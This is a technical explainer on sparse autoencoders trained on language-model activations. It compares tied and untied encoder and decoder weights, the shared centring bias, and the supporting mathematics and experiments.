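# Tied and untied encoder and decoder weights in sparse autoencoders

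## What the encoder and decoder do, and what it means to tie them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that a person can interpret. The encoder takes in a vector of activity and computes which of several thousand learned parts are present, and how strongly. The decoder adds those parts back together to approximate the original vector. The encoder and decoder each consist mostly of a matrix of weights, and the two matrices have the same shape once one is transposed. A designer can therefore use one matrix for both (tied weights) or train two separate ones (untied weights).

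Much of the later work builds on two papers from autumn 2023 that made opposite choices. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) tied the weights, while *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) did not. Both forms are still in use. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ties the weights, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the encoder and decoder separate parameters. The choice matters because tying assumes that the best direction for detecting something in a network is also the best direction for rebuilding it.

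### Activations, features and overlap

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, the activation vector $x \in \mathbb{R}^m$, for every token (a word or a piece of one). Studying this vector one coordinate, or neuron, at a time often fails because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron fires on Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations.

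Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out an explanation. On their account a feature, meaning a property of the input such as "this text is in French", corresponds to a direction in activation space and need not line up with any neuron. The activation is then a sum of the directions $g_j$ of whatever features are present, each scaled by its strength $a_j$:

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j g_j$$

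(This is an assumption, and probably not true of everything a network represents. Some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line, as Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, point out.)

A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues observed this in a tiny network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Overlap between rare features seldom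 does harm because they are rarely active at the same time.

How much overlap is unavoidable? There is an exact floor, the Welch bound, and *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) gives a short derivation. Take $n$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions and write out the $n \times n$ table of their dot products. The diagonal is all ones, so the eigenvalues of the table sum to $n$. At most $m$ of them are nonzero, so their squares sum to at least $n^2/m$, and that sum equals the sum of all the squared entries in the table. Subtract the $n$ ones on the diagonal, divide by the $n(n-1)$ entries left over, and the average squared overlap is at least $(n-m)/(m(n-1))$. Some pair must do no better than the average:

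$$\max_{i \neq j} |g_i \cdot g_j| \ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the bound is about 0.041. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports a mean absolute overlap of about 0.035 for random unit vectors in 512 dimensions, which is close to the bound, although the worst pairs overlap several times more than that. Features in a trained autoencoder can also overlap by much more than 4%, because the bound is a minimum that assumes directions spread out as evenly as possible. The directions that Bricken and colleagues recovered come in clusters, with small angles between features that mean similar things.

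Overlap matters because the simplest way to measure a feature is to take the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, and this reading also picks up every other active feature that is not perpendicular to it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines interference this way. A toy example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues stores three colours in a plane, with red at $(1, 0)$, green at $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue at $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. Each pair has a dot product of $-\tfrac12$. If red and green are both active at strength 1, the activation is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The readings for red, green and blue are then $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and $-1$, while the true strengths are 1, 1 and 0. Replacing negative readings with zero corrects blue, but red and green still read at half their true strengths, because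 each lowers the other's reading by $\tfrac12$.

The same example shows why sparsity is needed. A dark red (red at $\tfrac13$, green and blue at 0) and a pale salmon (red at 1, green and blue at $\tfrac23$) land on the same point of the plane, so the activation alone can't distinguish them. Choosing the dark red requires assuming that few features are active at once.

### The forward pass

A sparse autoencoder works backwards from a large collection of activations to a set of directions that could have produced them. It has $n$ hidden units, called latents, and usually $n$ is several times $m$. A latent may or may not end up matching a feature of the network, which is why the two need separate words. In the standard form, which Bricken and colleagues wrote down (with the letters $m$ and $n$ the other way round), the computation has three steps:

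$$\bar{x} = x - b_d$$
$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e \bar{x} + b_e)$$
$$\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The autoencoder subtracts the vector $b_d \in \mathbb{R}^m$ from the activation to centre it before encoding, and adds $b_d$ back after decoding. The encoder matrix $W_e$ has $n$ rows and $m$ columns. Multiplying the centred activation by it gives one number per latent, the encoder bias $b_e \in \mathbb{R}^n$ shifts each number up or down, and the ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero. The result is $f$, the list of latent activations, most of them zero. The decoder matrix $W_d$, with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, converts $f$ back into a vector of the original size.

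Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average over the data of

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The squared error rewards an accurate reconstruction. The L1 penalty is the sum of the latent activations, and it pushes most of them to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Ideally the penalty would be the number of active latents, but that number is not differentiable, so the L1 norm is used instead. The L1 norm also causes shrinkage, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates with a single latent. If the true value is 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + f$, and its minimum is at $f = \tfrac12$ rather than 1. Training also holds every column of $W_d$ at length 1, because otherwise it could lower the penalty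 without changing the reconstruction by halving all the latent activations and doubling all the columns.

The question of tying is easiest to see one latent at a time. Write $e_i$ for row $i$ of the encoder and $d_i$ for column $i$ of the decoder. Then

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (x - b_d) + b_{e,i}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Latent $i$ reads the activation along $e_i$ and writes to the reconstruction along $d_i$. Jedryszek and Crook call these the "detector" and "writer" directions. The equations don't require the two directions to be the same. Tying the weights means setting $W_e = W_d^\top$ throughout training, so $e_i = d_i$ for every latent.

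Substituting the sum of features for $x$ (and leaving the biases aside) shows what is at stake. If latent $i$ is supposed to track feature $i$, its reading is

$$e_i \cdot x \approx a_i\,(e_i \cdot g_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(e_i \cdot g_j)$$

and the sum on the right is the interference. With untied weights, training can turn $e_i$ to change that sum without touching $d_i$. With tied weights, any turn of the detector also turns the writer. Tying also fixes the length of $e_i$: a tied encoder inherits unit-length rows from the decoder, whereas an untied encoder can make one latent more sensitive than another.

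### The two designs of 2023

In this notation, the tied design of Cunningham and colleagues and the untied design of Bricken and colleagues compare as follows.

| Step | Tied design | Untied design |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | (none) | $\bar{x} = x - b_d$ |
| Encode | $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_d^\top x + b_e)$ | $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e \bar{x} + b_e)$ |
| Decode | $\hat{x} = W_d f$ | $\hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$ |
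| Loss | squared error plus L1 | squared error plus L1 |
| Unit length | decoder columns, hence also encoder rows | decoder columns only |
| Learned parameters | $W_d,\ b_e$ | $W_e,\ W_d,\ b_e,\ b_d$ |

The columns differ in both the weights and the bias. The two losses also differ in scale, which the columns don't show. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the coordinates of the vector but sum the L1 penalty, whereas Cunningham and colleagues sum both, so the same $\lambda$ would be a far heavier penalty in the untied design.

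The experiments differ even more than the equations. *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours*, by a co-author of the tied paper, lists the differences. The tied autoencoders trained on 10 million tokens and the untied ones on 8 billion. The tied ones mainly decomposed the residual stream (the running vector that every layer of a language model reads from and adds to), while the untied ones decomposed the neurons inside an MLP, one of the blocks that add to that stream. The untied training run also restarted latents that had stopped firing, and the tied one did not. Any of these differences could explain a gap between the two papers' results, so we can learn almost nothing about tying by comparing them.

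Tying the encoder and decoder weights roughly halves the number of parameters. In the run that Bricken and colleagues analysed most closely, $m = 512$ and $n = 4{,}096$, so one matrix holds $512 \times 4{,}096 = 2{,}097{,}152$ weights. The tied form therefore has about 2.1 million weights and the untied form about 4.2 million. The biases add only 4,096 parameters for $b_e$ and 512 for $b_d$. Tying saves memory but no multiplications in the forward pass, because the autoencoder still multiplies by the matrix once to encode and once to decode.

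### How researchers score an autoencoder

Five measures come up again and again in the experiments on tying.

*Reconstruction error* is the average of $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ over activations that the autoencoder did not train on.

*L0* is the average number of latents active on one input. Reconstruction error has to be judged alongside L0, since any autoencoder can lower its error by firing more latents. Researchers therefore train several autoencoders at different sparsities and compare their errors at equal L0. Even a perfect score on both would prove little on its own, because an infinitely wide autoencoder could in theory reconstruct everything with one latent per input (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025, *SAEBench*) and still explain nothing about the network.

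*Loss recovered* tests whether the reconstruction keeps what the language model needs. The experimenter replaces the activation with $\hat{x}$ in the middle of the model's computation and measures how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. With $H$ for the model's prediction loss,

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\hat{x}}}{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{original}}}$$

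where $H_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after replacing the activation with a vector of zeros. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%. The 79% that Bricken and colleagues report for their main run means that the reconstruction did 21% of the damage that deleting the MLP would have done. They regard such percentages as overestimates, because zeroing out a whole block of the model is an easy baseline to beat.

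A *dead latent* never fires, or almost never. The ReLU is flat below zero, so a latent that doesn't fire gets no gradient on its encoder weights and cannot move towards anything useful, as *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains. Its decoder column gets no gradient from the reconstruction error either, because that gradient is proportional to $f_i$, which is zero. The cutoff for "almost never" is a convention. In the main run of Bricken and colleagues, 168 of the 4,096 latents never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million.

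*Automated interpretability scores* replace a human judge with a language model. The model reads text on which a latent fires and writes a short description, then uses only that description to predict where the latent will fire in new text. Cunningham and colleagues score each latent by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. One latent described as "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and another described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. Bricken and colleagues used a rank correlation over 540 predictions per latent. Karvonen and colleagues instead have the judge pick out which of 14 passages activate the latent, and report its accuracy. Scores from different papers can't be compared directly, because a correlation of 0.5 and an accuracy of 0.5 mean very different things.

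A high score on this last measure shows that a latent is simple to summarise, but not that it matches a feature the network uses. When Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a language model whose weights they had shuffled at random, its latents got a higher median automated score than those from the real model. Many of them fired on one particular token, which is easy to describe and predict.

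### Tied weights, tied initialisation, tied bias

The word "tied" attaches to three separate choices, and papers do mix them up.

Tied weights share a single matrix, so $e_i = d_i$ throughout training. In tied initialisation, the encoder and decoder matrices start as transposes of each other but then train separately, so $e_i$ and $d_i$ can end up pointing in quite different directions. Karvonen and colleagues trained their suite of over 200 autoencoders this way and found the transposed start important for avoiding dead latents. Under the definitions here, those autoencoders have untied weights. Jedryszek and Crook correctly call the same practice tied initialisation in their methods, but one of their captions calls it "tied weights".

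An autoencoder with a tied bias subtracts a vector $b_d$ before encoding and adds the same vector back after decoding. The bias can be tied whether or not the encoder and decoder weights are. Bricken and colleagues tie the bias but not the weights. The autoencoder in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* ties both. Cunningham and colleagues tie the weights and have no decoder bias. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* ties neither, and its encoder takes in $x$ with nothing subtracted.

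*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) describes its autoencoders as having tied weights, much like those of Bricken and colleagues, whose weights were not tied. It then lists separate encoder and decoder matrices, and alongside its equations it calls only the bias tied. The tied bias is probably the source of the confusion. A reader can tell which kind of autoencoder a paper used by counting the weight matrices in the equations or, more reliably, in the code.

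"Tied weights" can also refer to sharing that does not involve the decoder. The encoder in the gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues has two paths, one that determines whether a latent fires and one that estimates how strongly. Their "tied weights" means that these two paths use the same directions, up to a rescaling of each, while the decoder matrix remains separate.

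## The shared bias that centres activations

The untied design of 2023 subtracts the vector $b_d$ before encoding and adds it back after decoding. Bricken and colleagues list this shared bias first among their changes to a standard autoencoder, ahead of untied weights, in a list that runs in rough order of importance. Adding $b_d$ at the output means the latents don't have to reconstruct the average activation. Subtracting it at the input doesn't expand what the network can compute, but it can affect training.

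### What the decoder bias saves

Bricken and colleagues studied activations taken just after a ReLU. These are never negative, so every neuron that ever fires has a positive mean activation.

For example, suppose such an offset gives every activation the form $(a_1, a_2, 10)$. Two features lie along the first two axes, and each fires at strength 1 on 1% of inputs, independently of the other. The mean is $(0.01, 0.01, 10)$, or approximately $(0, 0, 10)$. The third coordinate carries no information because it never changes.

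An autoencoder with no decoder bias can ignore the 10, which gives a squared error of $10^2 = 100$ on every input, or it can represent the 10 with a latent that has decoder direction $(0, 0, 1)$ and always fires. If that latent fires at strength $f$, this part of the loss is $(10 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 10 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, this gives $f = 9.5$ and a loss of 9.75 per input, nearly all of it L1 penalty. Since 9.75 is far below 100, training favours the latent. The autoencoder then has an uninformative latent, its L0 is higher by one, and shrinkage leaves its reconstruction 0.5 too low.

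A decoder bias of $(0, 0, 10)$ removes the whole penalty, because L1 applies only to latents. This holds for both tied and untied weights, so the 2023 tied design's lack of a decoder bias is a handicap separate from the tying.

### Starting at the geometric median

Training adjusts $b_d$ along with the weights, but Bricken and colleagues start it at the geometric median of the data. This is the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points:

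$$b_d^{\text{start}} = \arg\min_{b} \sum_{x} \lVert x - b \rVert_2$$

The mean minimises the sum of *squared* distances, and squaring gives distant points much more influence. If 99 activations lie at the origin and one lies at $(100, 0)$, the mean is $(1, 0)$ but the geometric median is the origin. Whenever more than half the data sit at a single point, that point is the geometric median, however far away the rest are.

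In the three-dimensional example, 98% of activations equal $(0, 0, 10)$ exactly, so the geometric median is $(0, 0, 10)$, while the rare features pull the mean slightly towards themselves. If real activations are at all like this, the geometric median is a reasonable guess at the activation when no rare feature is present. Bricken and colleagues give no reason for preferring it to the mean.

### Why the subtraction adds no new function

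Multiplying out the encoder's first step gives

$$W_e(x - b_d) + b_e = W_e x + (b_e - W_e b_d)$$

The bracket on the right is a fixed list of $n$ numbers, one per latent, so it can serve as an encoder bias. An autoencoder that subtracts $b_d$ therefore computes the same latents as one that subtracts nothing and has the encoder bias $b_e' = b_e - W_e b_d$. The conversion also works in reverse, with $b_e = b_e' + W_e b_d$. Because the latents are the same, the reconstruction, the L1 penalty and the loss are too, so both forms have the same minimum loss.

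This step doesn't depend on how $W_e$ relates to $W_d$, so the conclusion also holds with tied weights, where $W_d^\top$ replaces $W_e$. Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, from April 2024, makes the same point in a footnote and infers that the subtraction can only matter through training dynamics. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the equivalence to set the pre-encoder bias to zero "without loss of generality" before showing that their gated encoder is equivalent to a single linear layer with a modified ReLU.

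The argument holds only if $b_e$ is free. Without an encoder bias, subtracting $b_d$ would give the latents their only offset, $-W_e b_d$. This offset would be restricted, though, because the $m$ numbers in $b_d$ would have to set all $n$ thresholds.

### What the subtraction changes in training

Two ways of writing the same function can still train differently, because gradient descent acts on the parameters. Let $\delta_i$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to latent $i$'s reading, before the ReLU. The gradient on the encoder direction $e_i$ from one input is then

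$$\delta_i\,(x - b_d) \ \text{ with the subtraction}, \qquad \delta_i\, x \ \text{ without it.}$$

Suppose the first feature fires in the three-dimensional example, so that $x = (1, 0, 10)$. With $b_d = (0, 0, 10)$ subtracted, the gradient on $e_i$ lies along $(1, 0, 0)$, the feature's own direction. Without the subtraction, it lies along $(1, 0, 10)$, and 99% of its squared length is on the third axis, which carries no information. The encoder bias then has to compensate for any weight the encoder gains on that axis. Tied weights make this slightly worse because $e_i$ and $d_i$ are the same vector, so an update along the third axis also changes the latent's decoder direction.

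The subtraction also changes how the latents behave at the start of training. Suppose the encoder directions start as random unit vectors and $b_e$ starts at zero. In three dimensions the third coordinate of a random unit vector is uniform between −1 and 1, so without the subtraction each latent's reading has an offset between −10 and 10. A single feature of strength 1 can move the reading by at most 1, so for about nine latents in ten, one feature can't change whether the latent fires. Half of those latents fire on nearly every input. The rest almost never fire, and they get no gradient through the ReLU when they don't. More dimensions wouldn't help, because a random direction's overlap with the feature shrinks along with its overlap with the offset. If the autoencoder subtracts $(0, 0, 10)$ from its input from the first training step, the offset is gone, and about half the latents respond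 to each feature.

This benefit depends on the initial value of $b_d$, because subtracting a zero vector changes nothing on the first step. A designer who omits the subtraction can get the same initial function by starting with $b_e = -W_e b_d$, although the gradients will still differ afterwards.

### The evidence for the bias

The evidence is thin. Bricken and colleagues tested autoencoders on toy data with a constant offset. The autoencoders produced the "bounce plots" expected from earlier toy experiments only when they had a learned bias at both the decoder's output and the encoder's input. That test changed two things at once. Given the algebra above, only the output bias let the autoencoder represent something new, so the result supports having a decoder bias but is little evidence on whether to subtract it from the encoder's input. Bricken and colleagues offer intuition and anecdotal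 evidence for their modifications rather than rigorous ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time), partly because they introduced the changes at different times and the changes can interact.

They say the toy tests were prompted by observations from Marius Hobbhahn, probably those in *more findings on memorization and double descent*, a post on how small networks memorise data. In its simplest setting, a two-layer network learns to copy its input. The first bias lifts the hidden activations barely above zero so that the ReLU doesn't erase them. The role of the second bias is less clear, and its final values seem to depend largely on how the network was initialised. In a different toy model, the results changed noticeably when the bias didn't start at zero. These results suggest that biases and their starting values can matter, but none of the networks was a sparse autoencoder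 with a shared bias.

Google DeepMind tested the subtraction most directly by training sparse autoencoders with and without it. The effect depended on $\beta_1$, a setting of the Adam optimiser that controls how heavily each update relies on earlier gradients. At $\beta_1 = 0.99$, removing the subtraction made performance slightly worse. At $\beta_1 = 0$, the two versions performed about equally. The team found no setting in which removing the subtraction helped, so they kept it, although it made little difference at their default of $\beta_1 = 0$. One would expect the effect to depend on an optimiser setting if the subtraction changes only training dynamics.

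The subtraction may also explain a pattern among latents that almost never fire, which made up most of the latents in very wide autoencoders of the 2023 design. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work, found that their encoder directions were nearly identical, even across random seeds, while their decoder directions looked random. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) for February offers an explanation. Some of the language model's neurons are only weakly active across the whole dataset. After the autoencoder subtracts $b_d$, each of these neurons gives the encoder a nearly constant, nonzero input. For example, if a neuron stays near 0 and $b_d$ is 0.1 at that coordinate, the encoder always receives about −0.1, and a positive weight on that input acts as an extra negative bias. Gradients push a latent that has found no useful direction to fire less, so these weights grow and its other weights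 disappear.

This explains why the encoder directions look alike. According to Anthropic, the L1 penalty causes the underlying problem by silencing latents before they learn a useful direction. The trick would still work without the subtraction, because uncentred activations also have constant components. In the three-dimensional example, the raw 10 on the third axis would serve as an extra bias.

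### Which recipes kept the subtraction

In 2024, researchers differed on whether to subtract the shared bias before encoding, and both sides gave little explanation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, kept the subtraction in both their baseline and their gated autoencoders. In the gated version, both encoder paths start from $x - b_d$.

Anthropic, by contrast, dropped the subtraction the same month. The training recipe in its *Circuits Updates* (2024) for April feeds $x$ straight into the encoder. It keeps the decoder bias but starts both biases at zero, so it no longer uses the geometric median. The recipe rescales the whole dataset by one constant to give activations a standard average length, but it doesn't shift them. Anthropic gives no reason for dropping the subtraction, and the team hadn't ablated every decision. Their general policy was to adopt changes that consistently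 cut the loss by at least 1%, or that simplified the setup at roughly equal loss. Dropping a redundant subtraction would fit the second rule, though that is a guess.

The new recipe left fewer than 1% of latents dead at the end of training, without restarting any dead latents. So an autoencoder can avoid widespread latent death without the subtraction, at least on those models. This doesn't show that dropping the subtraction helped, because the recipe also made other changes, including starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, letting the decoder columns vary in length, and raising the sparsity penalty gradually.

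Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2025) changes the recipe again but still subtracts nothing from the activations. The decoder bias starts at zero, but the encoder bias no longer does. The team runs a sample of data through the encoder and sets each latent's bias so that the latent fires on a fraction $10{,}000/n$ of inputs, so roughly 10,000 latents fire on each input at the start. They think this is important for avoiding dead latents. At the start of training, it also has much of the effect of centring. In the three-dimensional example, a latent whose reading began with an offset of 7 would get a bias low enough to cancel it, and one with an offset of −7 would get a bias high enough to let it fire.

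The 2025 equations also cover models that take one vector $x$ and reconstruct a different vector $y$. In these models, $b_d$ belongs to the space of $y$, which may have a different number of dimensions from $x$, so subtracting it from the input would make no sense. Keeping the input and output biases separate avoids this problem, though Anthropic doesn't cite this as a reason for doing so.

Both conventions are still in use. *Feature Hedging*, a 2025 paper on narrow autoencoders, includes the subtraction in its standard form, and the two 2026 papers contrasted earlier differ on it. Since the two forms can compute the same functions, this difference alone is a weak reason to expect different results.

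### What else the decoder bias learns

The decoder bias can wrongly learn the direction of a feature that has no latent, whether or not the encoder subtracts the bias. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an autoencoder with a single latent on toy data containing two features. The features were perpendicular unit vectors in 50 dimensions and fired independently at strength 1, the first on 25% of inputs and the second on 20%. The data had no constant offset, so the ideal decoder bias was zero. The latent learned the first feature correctly, but the decoder bias learned the direction of the second, with magnitude 0.2.

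The 0.2 follows from the squared error. No latent tracks the second feature, so along its direction the autoencoder can only output a constant $c$. The expected squared error is

$$0.2\,(1 - c)^2 + 0.8\,c^2$$

which is smallest at $c = 0.2$, the feature's average strength. The error there is 0.16, compared with 0.20 at $c = 0$. The autoencoder gets this improvement by writing a faint copy of the feature into every reconstruction, including the 80% of cases where the feature is absent.

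Initialising the bias at the geometric median wouldn't prevent this. In this toy example, 60% of activations are exactly zero, so the geometric median is zero, which is the correct bias. Training would then move the bias away from zero, because the mean minimises squared error. In any autoencoder of this kind, the best $b_d$ for given latents is the average of whatever they fail to reconstruct.

Chanin and colleagues found the pattern consistently in their toy models, and suggest treating the decoder bias as a feature that is always on. An autoencoder trained on a language model probably lacks latents for many features, so its $b_d$ should contain a little of each missing feature whose average is nonzero. That makes it risky to read $b_d$ as the model's resting state. Subtracting these extra components need not harm the encoder, since $b_e$ can cancel the effect on the latents' readings.

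## The case for one direction per feature

Researchers tied weights long before sparse autoencoders were trained on language models, for reasons that had little to do with interpretability. In *Sparse Feature Learning for Deep Belief Networks*, Ranzato, Boureau and LeCun trained a sparse autoencoder on handwritten digits and image patches, and made the encoder and decoder share one matrix to keep the weights from growing. With separate matrices, the sparsity penalty favours ever longer decoder columns. The usual remedy was to rescale the columns during training, but Ranzato et al. considered this ad hoc because it obscures what the training minimises. With a shared matrix, longer decoder columns also produce larger latent activations, which makes the reconstruction worse.

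With an encoder bias, however, a tied latent can still reduce its penalty by using a longer direction. Suppose a feature always fires at strength 1. A tied latent whose direction has length 2 and whose bias is −1.5 activates at $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$ and writes back $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, so it reconstructs the feature perfectly at half the penalty. This doesn't work if the feature's strength varies, because at strength 0.8 the same latent writes back only 0.2. Holding the directions at unit length prevents the problem, and Cunningham and colleagues both do this and tie the weights.

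Tying weights was common but never standard. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008) describe it as an optional constraint in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*. Makhzani and Frey (2013) note in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* that autoencoders often have tied weights. They also tie the weights of their own autoencoder, which keeps only the $k$ largest latent activations on each input.

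The work on language models began with untied weights. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of Conjecture, an AI safety company, wrote *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* in December 2022. Their autoencoder has a separate encoder matrix with a bias, and a decoder with unit-length columns and no bias. Cunningham and colleagues, whose project Sharkey supervised, kept this design but used one matrix for both the encoder and the decoder, so of the two 2023 designs, theirs was the one that departed from the earlier work.

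### Three reasons for tying

In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues give three reasons for tying the weights. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be the same as the direction that defines it, or very similar. Tying also halves the memory the autoencoder needs and removes doubt about which of two learned directions to interpret.

Tying the weights saves memory, but the researchers had little need for this. They mainly studied activations with 512 or 1,024 dimensions, and a training run took under an hour on one GPU.

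With an untied autoencoder, a researcher has to decide whether "the direction of latent 12" means the encoder direction $e_{12}$ or the decoder direction $d_{12}$. Elhage and colleagues avoided a similar ambiguity in their earlier toy network, which compresses a list of feature strengths into fewer dimensions with a matrix $W$ and reads them back out with $W^\top$. They chose the transpose partly so that only one direction could count as the feature's own.

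A convention can settle that, though. Conjecture's 2022 report already treated the decoder columns as the learned features and ignored the encoder rows when scoring. On toy data with twice as many features as dimensions, the score was the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its most similar decoder column. At suitable settings, the decoder recovered the true features almost completely with untied weights.

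Tying also doesn't make the detecting and defining directions agree in any deep sense. It prevents them from differing. In a tied autoencoder without a decoder bias, one input gives the shared vector the gradient

$$\delta_i\, x \;-\; 2 f_i\,(x - \hat{x})$$

where the first term comes from its use as a detector ($\delta_i$ is again the derivative of the loss with respect to the latent's reading) and the second from its use as a writer. If the best detector and the best writer point in different directions, training settles on a compromise, and a researcher who interprets the result is interpreting the compromise. So the gain in clarity is only worth having if the two directions really should coincide.

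### When the transpose reads correctly

They should coincide when features don't overlap. Suppose the decoder columns match the features and are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and all are perpendicular. Then

$$d_i \cdot x = \sum_j a_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j) = a_i$$

and a tied encoder reads every feature's strength exactly. It is also the best possible encoder for the training loss. With orthonormal columns the loss splits into a separate term $(a_i - f_i)^2 + \lambda f_i$ for each latent, which is smallest at $f_i = \max(0,\ a_i - \lambda/2)$. A tied encoder with every bias at $-\lambda/2$ computes exactly this, so no other encoder could do better with that decoder, however elaborate.

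Only $m$ directions can be orthonormal in $m$ dimensions, and a sparse autoencoder usually has more latents than that. Makhzani and Frey write the reading in the general case as

$$W_d^\top x = a + Ha, \qquad H = W_d^\top W_d - I$$

where $H$ holds the overlaps between different columns and $Ha$ acts as noise. They then prove that the noise can be harmless. Let $\mu$ be the largest overlap between any two columns, and suppose $k$ features are active, with strengths between $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$. If

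$$k\mu \le \frac{a_{\min}}{2\,a_{\max}}$$

then the $k$ largest readings belong to the $k$ active features. The proof is short. Interference can lower an active feature's reading by at most $k\mu a_{\max}$, and it can raise an inactive feature's reading from zero by at most the same amount, so the two can't cross.

The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, $\mu$ is at least 0.041, so the theorem covers at most 12 active features of equal strength. If the strongest feature is five times as strong as the weakest, the limit falls to two. Features with similar meanings overlap by far more than 0.041, which lowers the limit further.

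On the other hand, the condition is sufficient and not necessary. In the earlier example of three colours in a plane, the overlaps are $\tfrac12$ in size, and with red and green both active $k\mu = 1$, twice the permitted maximum. Yet the two largest readings still belong to red and green. (Makhzani and Frey argue that because a trained autoencoder does find the right latents, its columns must have low overlap. Their theorem doesn't establish this, since it runs in the other direction.)

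Here the transpose gives strengths that are half their true values. The sparse coding algorithm behind Makhzani and Frey's design corrects them in a second step, which a single pass through a tied encoder lacks. After picking the active columns, the algorithm solves for the strengths that best reconstruct $x$ from those columns alone. For red and green, this gives 1 and 1.

The size of the error depends on the number of features relative to dimensions. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) places 100 features along unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions and reads them with the transpose, which leaves a little cross-talk. The pseudoinverse, which removes all cross-talk with this few features, gave the same loss to within 1%. No linear read-out can remove all cross-talk when there are more features than dimensions.

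### The first step of sparse coding

A tied encoder also falls out of a standard algorithm. Sparse coding means finding the best sparse latents for each input given a fixed decoder, and the classic method is the iterative soft-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA. Rolfe and LeCun (2013), in *Discriminative Recurrent Sparse Auto-Encoders*, give the version for latents that can't be negative. The loss to minimise is $\tfrac12\lVert x - W_d f\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$. Each iteration moves the latents a step of size $\alpha$ down the gradient of the squared error, subtracts $\alpha\lambda$ for the penalty, and sets negative values to zero:

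$$f^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f^{(t)} + \alpha\, W_d^\top (x - W_d f^{(t)}) - \alpha\lambda\big)$$

Starting from $f^{(0)} = 0$, the first iteration is

$$f^{(1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\alpha\,(W_d^\top x - \lambda)\big)$$

This is a tied encoder, scaled by $\alpha$, with the same negative bias on every latent. Without the factor of $\tfrac12$ in the loss, the threshold is $\lambda/2$, as in the orthonormal case. *Deep Non-Rigid Structure from Motion with Missing Data* (2019) credits Papyan with interpreting an ordinary network layer this way, with $\alpha = 1$. A trained autoencoder learns a separate bias for each latent, which is like giving each latent its own $\lambda$.

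The derivation shows that the transpose is a sensible choice for the first iteration, but not that it is the best choice for an encoder that runs only one. From the second iteration on, ISTA applies the transpose to $x - W_d f^{(t)}$, the part of the input that the current latents don't explain. If latent 7 fired only because it overlaps with latent 3, later iterations can reduce its activation. A tied encoder runs only the first iteration, which can't make this correction because no latent has fired yet.

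Rolfe and LeCun also provide some evidence that encoder and decoder directions can align when nothing forces them to. Their network runs ISTA-like iterations, but its encoder matrix, its decoder matrix and the matrix that makes latents suppress one another are separate parameters. They trained it to reconstruct handwritten digits, with 400 latents for images of 784 pixels. After this training, the angle between each latent's encoder row and decoder column was small, whether the network ran two iterations or eleven. When they trained the network further to classify the digits, many latents stayed aligned, but others came to represent whole digits, and their encoder rows ended up more than 0.7 radians (about 40°) away from their decoder columns.

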